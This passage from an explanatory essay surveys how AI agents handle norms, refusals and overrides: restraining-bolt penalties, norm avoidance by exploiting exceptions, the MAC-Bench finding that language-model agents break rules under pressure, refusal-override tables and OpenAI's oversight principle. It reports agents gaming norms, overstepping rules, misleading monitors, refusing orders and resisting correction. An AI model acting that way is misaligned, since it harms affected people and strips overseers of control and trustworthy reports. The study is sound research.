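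A related technique, the restraining bolt, is named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. It originally gave the agent an extra reward whenever its behaviour satisfied a rule written in temporal logic. This causes trouble with conditional norms, such as the rule that vehicles must stop if pedestrians are at a nearby crossing. A car logically satisfies this rule whenever there are no pedestrians, so it earns the reward without having to stop for anyone and can learn to dawdle to collect more. Agata Ciabattoni and Emery Neufeld, two of the researchers who later revised the technique, call this "procrastination" in AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025). They report that in some scenarios no choice of rewards works, because the agent either ignores the norm or procrastinates.

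*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) solved this by punishing violations instead of rewarding compliance. The car now gets no points at an empty crossing and loses points if it fails to stop at an occupied one. Separate penalties can represent contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, a car could lose points for being less than 10 metres from the vehicle behind it, and lose more if it then fails to slow down and leave extra space in front.

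But designers had to find the right penalties by trial and error and retrain the agent whenever a norm changed. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) introduced ordered normative restraining bolts, which treat each norm as a separate objective and rank the norms by importance. The paper proves that if the norms do not conflict, an agent that learns optimal behaviour will minimise violations over time. When norms conflict, an algorithm calculates how large the penalties must be for the agent to protect the highest-ranked norms first. Designers can also switch individual norms off and on again.

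This method makes S large enough that no gain from the task can justify an avoidable violation. It also sets p to 1, because the program that assigns penalties during training monitors everything the agent does. Once trained, the taxi needs no fines on the road to comply.

Tests of the method used a grid world modelled on strategy games, where an agent gathers and delivers resources. In one test, the agent had to stay out of dangerous areas but also reach a market by a deadline, and the deadline ranked higher. It could not leave its starting area without crossing a dangerous one, so it crossed once. Later it could have collected more resources by crossing another, but it took the permitted route.

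The proof applies to agents that have learned optimal behaviour, which is realistic on a small grid. A taxi meets far more situations than it can try in training, and learning methods for such settings usually find good behaviour but don't guarantee that it is optimal. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler have since combined restraining bolts with deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to cope with larger environments. In any environment, the designers choose the ranking. If they rank the speed limit above getting a patient to hospital, the taxi will learn to obey the limit even when this delays the patient.

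### Avoiding a norm without violating it

An agent trained to minimise violations has a reason to seek out situations where the norms do not apply. For example, a taxi that must send the city a report after each trip could avoid ever violating that norm by never formally ending a trip and treating each new passenger as an extra stop.

An agent can keep to the letter of a norm but defeat its purpose, often by deliberately triggering an exception. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this norm avoidance. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, some people adopted dogs partly so that they would be allowed out to walk them. In a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, the agent must not eat ghosts, but it may eat an orange ghost right beside it to protect itself. Because eating ghosts also earns points, the agent has an incentive to go and stand next to orange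 ghosts.

Alcaraz encountered the problem while testing π-NoCCHIO, a system that trains a learning agent under the supervision of software advisers. The advisers represent stakeholders, such as the user or the manufacturer, and present arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. A judging component decides, and the agent learns from the decision. The system can handle exceptions that a plain list of prohibitions would miss, but the agent can also learn to exploit each exception.

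To detect avoidance, Alcaraz has the agent learn two things separately: whether an exception has switched a norm off ("defeated" it), and whether its own behaviour is what the norm would have required. Acting contrary to a defeated norm is not a violation, but it counts against the agent if the agent was responsible for the defeat. An agent is responsible if it could have chosen another action that made the defeat less likely. In symbols, let Q_D(s, a, n) be the learned score for action a in state s, where 0 means that norm n will stay in force and −1 means that an exception will defeat it. The agent is responsible for choosing a if some available action x satisfies

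Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n)

The agent remembers this responsibility for the rest of the run, so it cannot trigger an exception early and use it innocently later.

Alcaraz then proposes three sets of priorities for choosing actions:

- **Lex** minimises violations, then minimises behaviour contrary to norms that the agent itself defeated, and only then maximises reward.
- **Lex-C** adds that, among ways of reaching its goals, the agent should prefer the one that complies most fully, even with norms that something else defeated.
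- **Lex-O** is like Lex-C but lets the agent use an exception that it triggered while properly pursuing another of its goals.

Suppose the speed limit has an exception for taxis carrying a patient. Under Lex, a taxi that chooses to pick up a patient is responsible for switching the limit off, so it still drives at 50, which defeats the purpose of the exception. Lex-O allows the taxi to speed if collecting patients is one of its assigned goals and it reached this goal without breaking any norms. Lex-O therefore requires designers to list the taxi's legitimate goals in advance. Lex does not require this list, but it treats a taxi sent to collect a patient the same as one that picked up a patient as an excuse to speed.

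Alcaraz thinks norm avoidance is difficult or impossible to prevent in people. For example, they can lie about why they wanted a dog, and a law against adopting one as a pretext would probably also penalize genuine dog lovers. He argues that artificial agents cannot have insincere intentions. That is plausible for a small learning agent whose scores designers can inspect, but less so for a language model, whose stated reasoning can mislead its monitors, as Mythos 5's did.

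### Asking what a norm is for

An agent can also handle exceptions by considering the purpose of the norm. Bench-Capon and Modgil propose giving the agent a ranked set of values, such as safety and progress. The agent then determines which values each available action would promote or harm, and it may break a norm if obeying would harm the values the norm exists to protect.

They work through the British rule of driving on the left, which is meant to let everyone travel safely and without delay. Suppose a stationary obstacle blocks the left lane, another car is approaching on the right, and both cars have room to stop. The first driver's options compare as follows:

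| Action | Keeps to the rule? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Continue or slow down | yes | Hits the obstacle |
| Stop | yes | Everyone is safe, but the driver makes no progress |
| Move to the right lane | no | Avoids a crash if the other car stops, which delays it |
| Mount the pavement | no | Endangers any pedestrians |

Most drivers would stop here, because they put safety above progress and can't be sure the other car will stop. But if there is no approaching car, moving to the right lane harms none of these values and is better than stopping or mounting the pavement. The driver can use the same reasoning to decide both whether to break the rule and how. A penalty planner could reach the same answer, but only if its designers had already given each violation a suitable number of points.

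An agent need not reason this way all the time. Bench-Capon and Modgil borrow the moral philosopher Richard Hare's idea that people usually follow principles they have already learned and think a problem through from the beginning only when it is unusual. People can then keep the conclusion as an exception to the principle and use it in similar cases.

Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest drawing the ranking of values from court decisions and traditional stories. A judge who decides between two conflicting precedents often reveals which value matters more, and people wrote fables to teach such priorities. They argue that machine learning from large sets of cases is less suitable because it finds common rules, whereas a single decision by a high court can establish an exception. They accept that a society may tolerate several rankings and that some variety among agents may be useful. But some rankings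 are unacceptable, such as one that lets an agent order a service, receive it and refuse to pay despite having plenty of money.

### A duty to deviate

Singh and Singh go further and claim that an agent may sometimes have a duty to break a norm. They draw on Henry David Thoreau, who held that citizens must break a law that requires them to do injustice to others, and on court cases about people who had to choose between a rule and its consequences.

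In *Tarasoff*, a California case, a patient told his psychiatrist that he intended to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychiatrist alerted campus police but did not warn her or her parents, and the patient killed her two months later. The state's Supreme Court held that her parents had a claim against the psychiatrist for failing to warn. Therapists must normally keep what patients tell them confidential, but here doing so was wrong. By the same reasoning, a taxi would fail in a duty if it stayed in its lane and hit a pedestrian it could have avoided by crossing a solid line into an empty lane.

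An agent's duty to disobey a norm covers only harm that it could foresee. Singh and Singh take this limit from *Palsgraf*, a New York case in which railway workers helped a man onto a moving train and he dropped a package that contained fireworks. The fireworks exploded and knocked over a scale, which injured a woman on the platform. The court held that the railway was not negligent, because its workers could not have foreseen harm to her. Likewise, an agent has no duty to disobey if it cannot predict that obeying will cause harm, or if the connection between obeying and the harm is too remote.

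Singh and Singh list several possible reasons for deviating. An agent may want to protect the interests or values of the people it serves, to help the public, or to protest against the norm. None of these is sufficient in itself. One of their examples is a car that drives at night with its headlights off to hide its passenger from nosy neighbours, which few road authorities would accept. They therefore test each deviation in three ways, adapted from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. If a car crosses to the wrong side of the road and explains that it was avoiding a collision, the questions are:

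- **Objective:** was a collision really about to happen?
- **Subjective:** did the car believe that it was?
- **Practical:** was the manoeuvre sensible in the circumstances, or did it risk several head-on crashes to avoid a minor bump?

A car with a faulty sensor could pass the subjective test and fail the objective one. The cost inequality includes none of these tests, since a false belief that raises g counts as much as a true one.

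### Two kinds of weight

Reasons for and against breaking a norm often have to be compared, and a single score for each option can hide an important difference. Some reasons make an action acceptable without making it compulsory. Slavkovik and colleagues therefore adapt a model by the philosopher Chris Tucker that gives each reason two weights. When an agent compares option a with option b, the justifying weight JW(a ‖ b) measures how strongly the reasons support choosing a. The requiring weight RW(a ‖ b) measures how strongly they count against choosing b. The agent applies two tests:

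- a is acceptable against b if JW(a ‖ b) ≥ RW(b ‖ a).
- a is decisive against b, meaning that b is ruled out, if RW(a ‖ b) > JW(b ‖ a).

Their worked example concerns an activist who objects to a social media platform's ban on certain health-related images. The activist can obey the ban, post covertly, or commit civil disobedience by posting openly in protest and accepting the sanction. The first comparison is between protesting and obeying:

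| Reason | Favours | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | protesting | 3 | 2 |
| Pressure for reform | protesting | 3 | 2 |
| Taking an open stance | protesting | 2 | 1 |
| Avoiding a ban from the platform | obeying | 2 | 2 |
| Preserving general compliance | obeying | 2 | 1 |

Protesting is acceptable because the reasons for it have a total justifying weight of 8, which is at least as great as the total requiring weight of 3 for obeying. Protesting is also decisive because its requiring weight of 5 is greater than the justifying weight of 4 for obeying.

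The totals are closer when protesting is compared with covert posting. Protesting is acceptable because 6 ≥ 4, and decisive because 4 > 3. It therefore beats both alternatives, and the activist posts openly. If several options had remained acceptable, a third "commending" weight would have ranked them.

In this model, the threat of a sanction is only one of the reasons an agent weighs. The chance of escaping detection is another, and it favors covert posting over open protest. A purely financial agent is the special case that gives weight only to the gain and the expected fine.

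Slavkovik and colleagues chose the weights to illustrate the model and did not measure them. The result depends heavily on some of them. If the requiring weight of public health fell from 2 to 1, the total for protesting would be 4, equal to the 4 for obeying. Both options would then be acceptable, so the activist could protest but would no longer have to. Overturning the finding that protest is acceptable would take a larger change, because the requiring weight for obeying would have to rise from 3 to 9. An institution reviewing such a decision would want to know where the weights came from, particularly since an agent could adjust them to justify breaking a norm.

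An agent can also be wrong about what a norm is for, or about what would help. Singh and Singh describe a volunteer who helps poor borrowers fill in loan applications and overstates a client's income so that the client can buy an expensive house. The volunteer means well, but the client may be unable to afford the repayments. If the volunteer instead overstates the income to make up for the bank's bias against minorities, Singh and Singh think the same false statement may pass all three tests, although an outsider who saw only the form could not tell the two cases apart.

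The taxi could make a similar mistake by speeding on an empty road at night because there is nobody to hit, when the city may have set the limit to keep the noise down outside a hospital. A norm can reflect information that an agent lacks, and an agent that obeys a norm only when it understands its purpose loses the benefit of that information. This is a good reason for an agent to comply by default and deviate only when the harm from obeying is clear and immediate, as Singh and Singh's condition of foreseeability also suggests.

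### Language models under pressure

Agents built on language models usually have no explicit inequality or table of weights, but researchers can observe what they do when following a rule gets in the way of finishing a task. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this purpose called MAC-Bench. It contains 4,128 scenarios based on 847 rules from sources such as European and Chinese data protection law, the EU AI Act and common security standards.

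AI agents do most of the work of building the tests. One extracts rules from the legal texts in a form a program can check. Another takes an ordinary task, such as preparing a salary report, and adds pressure to break the rules. The request may come from a supposed chief executive, set a tight deadline, appeal to sympathy or be deliberately vague. A third agent builds a simulated workplace with databases, file systems and other services. An auditor then checks everything the tested agent did, since the report may look proper even if the agent exported an entire database to write it.

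Zhao and colleagues tested 12 models under a combination of authority and urgency. The success rate is the percentage of tasks completed. The compliance rate starts at 100 percent and falls with each rule broken, with more serious violations counting for more. Some of the results were:

| Model | Success rate | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.2% | 35.2% |
| Gemini-3 | 97.1% | 28.4% |
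| Claude-3.5 | 94.5% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.9% | 19.8% |
| Claude-3 | 91.4% | 52.1% |

No model scored higher than Claude-3 on compliance. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two rates the "Machiavellian gap" and interpret it as evidence that agents strategically break rules to succeed. In a separate comparison of six models, compliance without pressure was between 94 and 99 percent, so the models were able to follow the rules.

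The results for each kind of pressure suggest that strategy only partly explains the violations. Claimed authority reduced compliance by 49 percentage points on average, vague instructions by 38 and urgency by 35. A model that skips a security check because the "chief executive" has approved it may believe that a chief executive can waive the rule. It would then have misjudged who can grant an exception, rather than decided that success is worth a violation. This mistake would need a different remedy, since a heavier penalty would not teach the model whose permission counts.

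Compliance also depends on how designers organise the agents. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, a single agent that wrote out its reasoning before each step had a compliance rate of 72.1 percent. When the same model ran as a hierarchy of agents that divided up the work, compliance fell to 38.5 percent, while success rose from 88.5 to 96.8 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that responsibility becomes diffuse, so that an agent that only has to write a database query does not consider the privacy policy, and the agent that combines the results does not check how the others got them. Dividing the work need not have this effect, since a team whose agents debated their decisions reached 70.3 percent compliance. However, the frameworks differ in several respects, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

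The models in MAC-Bench are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may behave differently. The benchmark records violations without punishing them, so it cannot show whether a fine would change these agents' behavior. It also lowers the compliance score for every violation, including any that Bench-Capon and Modgil would defend, so a model that broke a privacy rule to save someone's life would score worse than one that followed the rule and let the person die.

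## Refusing a command, and who may override the refusal

A passenger who tells a driverless taxi to take the high street is giving it a command, whereas the city's speed limit is a norm. The speed limit has a purpose, and the city enforces it with cameras and fines. The passenger need not explain her choice, and if the taxi takes the riverside road anyway, she can do little except complain or book with another company next time. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues draw this distinction in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*. They recall a story from a 1990 paper about a household robot that agrees to fetch a beer and then decides to do something else. Its annoyed owner sends it back to the manufacturer, which is about the only sanction an owner has.

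A command becomes a duty when a standing norm requires the agent to follow it. Suppose the taxi's maker has given it the norm "if a passenger gives an instruction about the trip, follow it". When a passenger tells the taxi to take the high street, the instruction creates a norm instance that requires this taxi to take that route on this trip. If the taxi knowingly takes the riverside road instead, it disobeys the maker's norm. Without the standing norm, the same refusal would not be a violation.

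If the passenger orders the taxi to drive at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, the maker's norm requires the taxi to obey, but the city's norm forbids it to speed. If the taxi refuses, it complies with the city's norm but violates the maker's. The maker can avoid this conflict by limiting its norm to lawful instructions, so that the taxi has no duty to obey an order to speed.

### Five tests for an order

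Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five questions that a robot should settle before it accepts an order to do X:

1. Knowledge: does it know how to do X?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do X?
3. Priority and timing: can it do X right now?
4. Social role: does its role oblige it to do X for this person?
5. Permissibility: would doing X violate a normative principle?

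An order to a taxi with a flat battery fails the capacity test, and an order to one already carrying somebody else fails the timing test. A passenger's order to change a setting reserved for the owner fails the role test, and an order to drive along the pavement fails the permissibility test. Briggs and Scheutz observe that most robots so far have needed to refuse orders only because they didn't know how to carry them out or weren't able to. As robots become more capable, they will more often receive orders that they could carry out but shouldn't.

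Their own robot handles the role and permissibility tests with a single rule. In the notation of deontic logic, it adopts p as a goal if

O(p) ∧ ¬P(¬p)

In standard deontic logic, the two halves of this formula mean the same thing. Here, the obligation depends on who gives the order. A "supervisor" can give ordinary orders, but only an "administrator" can give certain reserved ones. The permission depends on safety, because the robot may leave undone anything that might harm an agent, including itself. The robot can therefore be obliged to follow an order and also permitted not to, and in that case it does not adopt the goal.

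Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated this with a Nao, a small humanoid robot. It sat down and stood up when a person told it to, but when told to walk forward, it declined, explaining that its sonar detected no support ahead. The person repeated the order, and the robot objected that walking was unsafe. It walked forward after the person promised to catch it.

The robot agreed to walk because of the person's promise, not the person's authority. The promise gave the robot an exception to its rule about edges, so walking no longer counted as unsafe. Trusting the promise was reasonable because only the robot would have fallen if it had been false. A self-driving taxi should be slower to accept a passenger's word that nobody is on the crossing, because a pedestrian could be hurt if the passenger is wrong.

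The demonstration was a proof of concept, and the researchers wrote the explanations for each kind of refusal by hand. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) have since argued that robots also need to phrase their refusals well.

### The guide dog

Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse an order to cross the road when a car is coming. Mirsky calls this intelligent disobedience and describes five steps, proposed with the computer scientist Peter Stone, by which a guide robot could do the same:

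1. Global objectives: it keeps standing goals in view, such as the handler's safety.
2. Local objectives: it works out what the handler wants at the moment.
3. Plan recognition: it infers how the handler intends to get it.
4. Consistency check: it tests whether that plan fits the objectives.
5. Mediation: if the plan does not fit, it proposes another, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the order.

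Plan recognition adds to the tests of a single order by letting a robot consider where the order leads. In one of Mirsky's examples, the handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads towards a crossing that the handler cannot safely manage. A robot that considered only the turn would obey and then have to refuse at the kerb, whereas one that had inferred the plan could suggest another route before the turn. The inference may be wrong, since the handler might be going to a shop just short of the crossing, and this is a good reason to start with a suggestion.

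Mirsky thinks that the form of disobedience should match how much autonomy the agent has. One doubtful example, for a low level of autonomy, is a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document even after the user has dismissed the suggestion. Mirsky writes elsewhere in the paper that the user should decide whether to accept corrections at this level. That seems right, because a lawyer may have chosen the odd wording deliberately and there is time to ask. The guide dog's disobedience is much easier to justify, because the dog can see a car that the handler cannot and there is no time to discuss it.

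### Which refusals a user may override

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues assume that a machine can be wrong to refuse an order. They propose that it check each order for feasibility, then safety, then conflicts with norms, and finally efficiency, meaning whether the order would take it away from something more important or duplicate another agent's job. If it refuses, it must give its reasons, and the user may sometimes override the refusal. The table applies their answers to the taxi. The off-road trip and the U-turn are their examples.

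| Ground for refusing | Example | May the user override? |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | The battery is flat | no |
| Unsafe for the user | Letting the passenger out beside fast traffic | yes |
| Unsafe for the surroundings | Driving through a crowd | no |
| Unsafe for the machine | Going off-road and damaging the car | in an emergency |
| Unethical | Following the passenger's former partner | yes |
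| Antisocial | Sounding the horn all night | yes |
| Illegal | Making an illegal U-turn on an empty street | yes |
| Inefficient | Abandoning a booked pick-up | in an emergency |

The explanation a machine should give depends on why it did not carry out the command. If it tried and failed, it should give a record of what it attempted and what happened. If it refused for safety, it should give a safety analysis, and if it refused because of a norm, it should give the reasons for the norm. To override a refusal, the user has to show that they have the authority to do so and accept liability. Overriding a refusal based on a norm also requires a structured dialogue.

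Long explanations have drawbacks, however. Mirsky cites research by Mor Vered and co-authors in which operators trusted a system more and performed better when they could ask for information as needed than when they received a fixed series of explanations. A taxi might therefore tell passengers only that the turn is illegal, and explain further if they ask.

The machine proposed by Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues does not examine every order, because that would be inefficient. Designers could list the orders to question, set thresholds that trigger a check, or let the machine learn which orders tend to need checking. For instance, if too many accidents have happened after people took the wheel at night, a car might refuse to hand over control at night.

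In the rows on safety, who may override a refusal depends on consent. A user can accept a risk to themselves, but an industrial robot's operator may not accept a risk for nearby workers who have not agreed to it. The principle is sensible, but the categories do not always follow it. The paper's example of a risk to the user is a surgeon who wants a risky approach that a medical robot refuses to take. That risk falls on the patient, and the surgeon's willingness to take it is little evidence that the patient has agreed to it.

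The guide dog's refusal also fits the table badly. The table allows users to override refusals that protect only themselves, but Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues place this refusal among those the person should have no power to override, because obeying would cause serious harm. The two positions are compatible if an override counts only when the user understands the danger, since a blind handler who does not know about the car has not accepted the risk of being hit by it.

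### Overriding a refusal to break the law

The most contestable entry lets a user override a refusal to act illegally. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues reason that machines are tools that extend people's will, so a person should be able to make a machine violate a norm as long as they understand that it will do so and accept liability. People can already break the law with an ordinary car and answer for it afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, a passenger forces the taxi into an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital sooner. Such a passenger might die if they could not override the taxi.

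The same entry also covers a passenger who is merely in a hurry and points out that there are no cameras or police on the street. It covers much worse orders too, such as telling an assistant to send phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. The assistant refuses on ethical and legal grounds, so the table lets the user override it. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues list their examples in rising order of how acceptable an override would be, and they rank overriding this refusal as more acceptable than overriding a refusal to make a U-turn to reach the hospital. But the people who receive the emails, like the workers beside the robot, have not consented.

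One remedy is to apply the strictest entry in the table whenever a refusal has several grounds, and to treat any serious harm to third parties as a safety matter. The user could then override a refusal to make a U-turn on an empty street, but not a refusal to send phishing emails or drive at 70 past a school. On the hospital trip, the user could override the refusal only if the turn endangered no one else. This gives the user much less power to break the law than the table suggests, but is easier to defend.

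Liability also may not transfer as simply as the proposal assumes. In California, police send the notice of a driverless car's moving violation to its manufacturer, whatever the passenger agreed to. A manufacturer subject to that rule has little reason to offer the override.

### When obedience works better

The case for letting machines refuse assumes that they judge well. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analysed what happens when they do and when they don't. In their model, a robot and a person want the same outcome. The person knows what it is but sometimes gives the wrong order, while the robot has to infer what the person values from the orders. The probability that the person orders action a is proportional to

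exp(Q(a)/β)

where Q(a) is the value of the action to the person and β measures how prone they are to mistakes. Suppose the riverside road is worth 10 points to a regular passenger and the high street 8. If β is 2, she orders the high street by mistake about 27 percent of the time. An obedient taxi then costs her 2 points, or about half a point per trip on average. A taxi that had learned her preferences would ignore the mistaken orders.

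Milli and colleagues define the "autonomy advantage" as the extra value a robot can expect to gain by choosing for itself instead of following the order. This advantage is zero whenever the robot obeys, so it can outperform an obedient robot only by sometimes disobeying. They prove that the best possible robot, given a correct model of the person, never does worse on average than an obedient one. The best possible robot should always obey only if the person never makes mistakes.

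A robot with an incorrect model can do worse. Suppose the taxi assumes that passengers care only about time and price, and it can offer three routes:

| Route | Minutes | Euros |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 10 |
| Riverside road | 15 | 15 |
| Ring road | 20 | 20 |

A passenger orders the taxi to take the riverside road because she gets carsick on every other road. The taxi's model doesn't include carsickness, and no weighting of time and price would make her prefer that route, because it always scores exactly halfway between the other two. The taxi therefore concludes that she has made a mistake and takes the motorway.

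Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of error with robots choosing among 10 actions. Robots whose models lacked some relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made robots obey more than necessary, but they still did better than those that always obeyed. Designers should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

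A robot can also test its own model of human preferences. If it estimates them in one common way, it should nearly always agree with the first order it receives, so frequent disagreement suggests that its model is missing something. In the simulations, a robot obeyed its first ten orders while checking whether it would have followed each one had it come first. If it failed the check, it went on obeying. This improved results when the model was missing features and did not worsen them in the long run when it wasn't. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

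In the model, only the person and the robot have a stake in the outcome, so the analysis supports deferring to a passenger about routes but not about driving at pedestrians, whose interests it omits. The value of a trip also depends only on what the taxi does, not on who decided it, so the autonomy advantage does not count what a passenger loses when she wants to choose her own route, even badly, and the taxi refuses.

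### Refusing a task without resisting correction

A machine could apply the same tests to an order to stop as to any other command. Suppose a taxi's owner orders it to pull over because its sensors are faulty. The taxi uses those sensors and concludes that pulling over would endanger a cyclist. In the override table, a refusal that protects others is final, so the owner could not stop the taxi even though its refusal was based on faulty sensors. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues ask whether people should keep the power to override a machine's safety calculations, and find the answer unclear because people also misuse that power.

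Mirsky proposes that human designers keep ultimate control, and also worries that if an agent can disobey instructions, someone may manipulate it into disobeying its own safeguards, so the mechanism for disobedience needs protection too.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the public description of how its models should behave, separates refusing a task from resisting correction. The 2025 version ranked instructions in a chain of command that the current version keeps. At the top are "root" rules, which nobody can override in a conversation. Below them come OpenAI's system-level rules, then instructions from developers and users, and finally guidelines, which context alone is enough to override. A model that could not fulfil an instruction had to say so explicitly. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI does not train models to obey only the instructions the company considers good for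 society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

The rule for illegal orders is the opposite of the one in the override table, because a user cannot lift it by accepting liability. The root rules of 2025 already required models to avoid violating laws, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the October 2026 revision emphasizes this more.

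The October revision also added a root principle on human oversight, described in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). A model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut it down, and must pause or abandon a task when they tell it to. It may not hide relevant information, obstruct a correction or evade monitoring, whether directly or indirectly. If it disagrees, it should raise the matter through legitimate channels where they exist. OpenAI's reason is that a model's judgement can be wrong even when the model is confident. The previous version, from August 2026, told models not to aim to escape shutdown but had no separate principle on cooperating with oversight.

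Under a rule like this, the taxi could refuse to speed and explain why, but it could not fake an engine fault to avoid speeding. It would also have to pull over for the owner, whatever it thought about the cyclist, though it could mention the cyclist first. The taxi would still have to judge whether the person giving the order has the authority to do so. That is usually easier to check than whether the order is wise, and a faulty sensor is less likely to distort the answer.

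Another root rule requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless they are explicitly instructed otherwise. The rule addresses the kind of reasoning Claude Mythos 5 used when it kept attacking real systems. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects of an action, not just side effects.

For ordinary requests, OpenAI wants models to consider what users would want on reflection without deciding for them. In one example, a user who once asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. The model should ask whether the user means to make an exception, and OpenAI counts both ordering at once and flatly refusing as mistakes. Milli and colleagues' ideal robot would instead act on its best estimate of what the user values. Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples in OpenAI's Model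 Spec have answers too obvious to help a model in hard cases.

Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec, which consists mainly of principles and rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. Both kinds of document only guide training. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so the duty to accept shutdown is itself a norm that a model can violate. Operators still need a way to stop a model without its cooperation.

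## How an institution can tell kinds of disobedience apart

A speed camera can show that a taxi was doing 62 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, but the city's best response depends on why the taxi was speeding. The city might fine the owner, waive the fine, uncover a hidden sign or reconsider the limit. Slavkovik and colleagues propose a procedure for making this choice, which first separates unintentional violations from disobedience and then sorts disobedience into four types.

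### Six examples, four types

Three of their six examples are the speeding taxis already described: the one in a hurry on an empty road, the one with a medical emergency on board, and the one with the rich owner. The other three are:

- The household robot that fails to fetch a beer now has a low battery and goes to its charging station instead. Its owner has already had two beers and may be too drunk to notice.
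- A robot guide dog refuses to cross on a green pedestrian light because a car is running the red light.
- A social media platform forbids explicit images, including images of female nipples, and an automated moderator bans users who post them. Activists post them anyway, because pictures of breastfeeding and breast self-examination benefit public health.

The philosopher Bernard Gert called a violation strongly justifiable if all impartial, reasonable people would publicly allow it, weakly justifiable if only some would, and unjustifiable if none would. On this scale, Slavkovik and colleagues rate the emergency taxi and the guide dog as strongly justifiable, and the household robot and the other two taxis as unjustifiable. But those two taxis call for different responses, because more cameras would discourage the one that relies on not being seen, while the other taxi's rich owner would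 welcome the attention.

They therefore compare violations by the argument the agent offers, whether it wants others to know, its attitude to the sanction, and the response it expects from the institution:

| Type | Examples | Argument offered | Publicity | Sanction | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | Taxi on the empty road, household robot | none | hides the violation | wants to avoid it | none |
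| Justified exception | Emergency taxi, guide dog | justification | indifferent | wants to avoid it | the norm does not detach |
| Civil disobedience | Activists | explanation | wants others to see | accepts it | the norm changes |
| Trolling | Rich owner's taxi | none | wants others to see | accepts it | the sanction changes |
| Unintentional violation | (none of the six) | excuse | indifferent | wants to avoid it | none |

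A directly disobedient agent may offer an excuse or an explanation, but it has no justification. The troll's "expected response" is perhaps better read as what the institution ought to do, since an owner who enjoys paying fines does not obviously want the city to replace the fines with something worse.

Telling kinds of disobedience apart depends largely on the agent's argument for disobeying. Activists and trolls both act openly and accept the sanction, so an institution that knew only whether an agent did those two things could not distinguish an activist from a troll. It also could not distinguish an emergency from an honest mistake.

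### Civil disobedience

Gert held that people usually commit civil disobedience because they believe a law is causing serious and unnecessary evil, and that disobedience is justified only if they have some reason to think it will help reduce that evil. Mathias Klang argued in 2004 that society should tolerate civil disobedience online for the same reasons as elsewhere. In the literature Slavkovik and colleagues draw on, protesters object to a law on moral grounds and break it in public. Non-violence is preferable because violence distracts from the message, but Klang does not require it. Other writers add that protesters should accept punishment and break only the norms they object to. The activists would fail to meet that last condition if they also broke into the platform's servers to disable the moderator.

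The procedure uses a shorter list of conditions for civil disobedience: the agent must declare the violation publicly, give an explanation that holds up when checked, present the act as a call to change the rule, and signal that it will accept the sanction. It does not require a moral cause or a harmless act. A taxi company that wanted higher speed limits to earn more could qualify by announcing that its cars would speed past a school and then paying the fines. The institution still sanctions civil disobedience by default, so the company would gain only an entry in the record that officials consult when they review the norms.

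In the activists' case, the artificial agent is the moderator, and the protesters appear to be people. An artificial agent could easily publish a protest statement. Whether it could meaningfully accept a sanction depends on what loss the sanction imposes and who bears it.

### From event to response

The institution handles each event in seven steps:

1. **Record the event.** The case file contains who did what and when, the circumstances, evidence such as camera logs, an account of what happened, and any argument the agent offers.
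2. **Detach the norms.** The institution works out which norm instances applied in those circumstances and resolves any conflicts between them.
3. **Test for violation.** If the agent violated none of them, the institution closes the case.
4. **Seek missing information.** If records are inconsistent, or nobody knows whether the agent had a reason, the institution investigates. If it learns something new about the circumstances, it repeats steps 2 and 3.
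5. **Check the claims.** An argument passes if it is relevant to the violation, fits the recorded account, and does not contradict reliable evidence.
6. **Waive or classify.** If the agent has a valid justification and the institution's policy permits a waiver, the case is a justified exception. Otherwise the institution assigns one of the other types.
7. **Respond.** The response depends on the type.

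To classify a violation that it has not waived, the institution goes through these tests in order and stops at the first that fits:

- The violation is **unintentional** if the agent has a valid excuse.
- It is **civil disobedience** if it meets the four conditions above.
- It is **trolling** if the agent publicises it, offers no argument, shows signs of provocation such as boasting, and treats the sanction as the point of the act.
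- Otherwise it is **direct disobedience**.

Publicity here means the agent's own declaration. A taxi does not become a protester or a troll because a camera happened to film it.

The institution sanctions direct disobedience and checks whether its monitoring needs to improve. It often responds more mildly to unintentional violations, and uses them to find norms that it should make clearer. It sanctions civil disobedience and records the protest for the officials who review the norms. It also sanctions trolls but keeps them out of that review, although their behaviour may show that the sanctions need changing. If new evidence leads the institution to reclassify a case, it records the change and keeps the earlier decision on file.

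### Why the norms and the enforcement policy are separate

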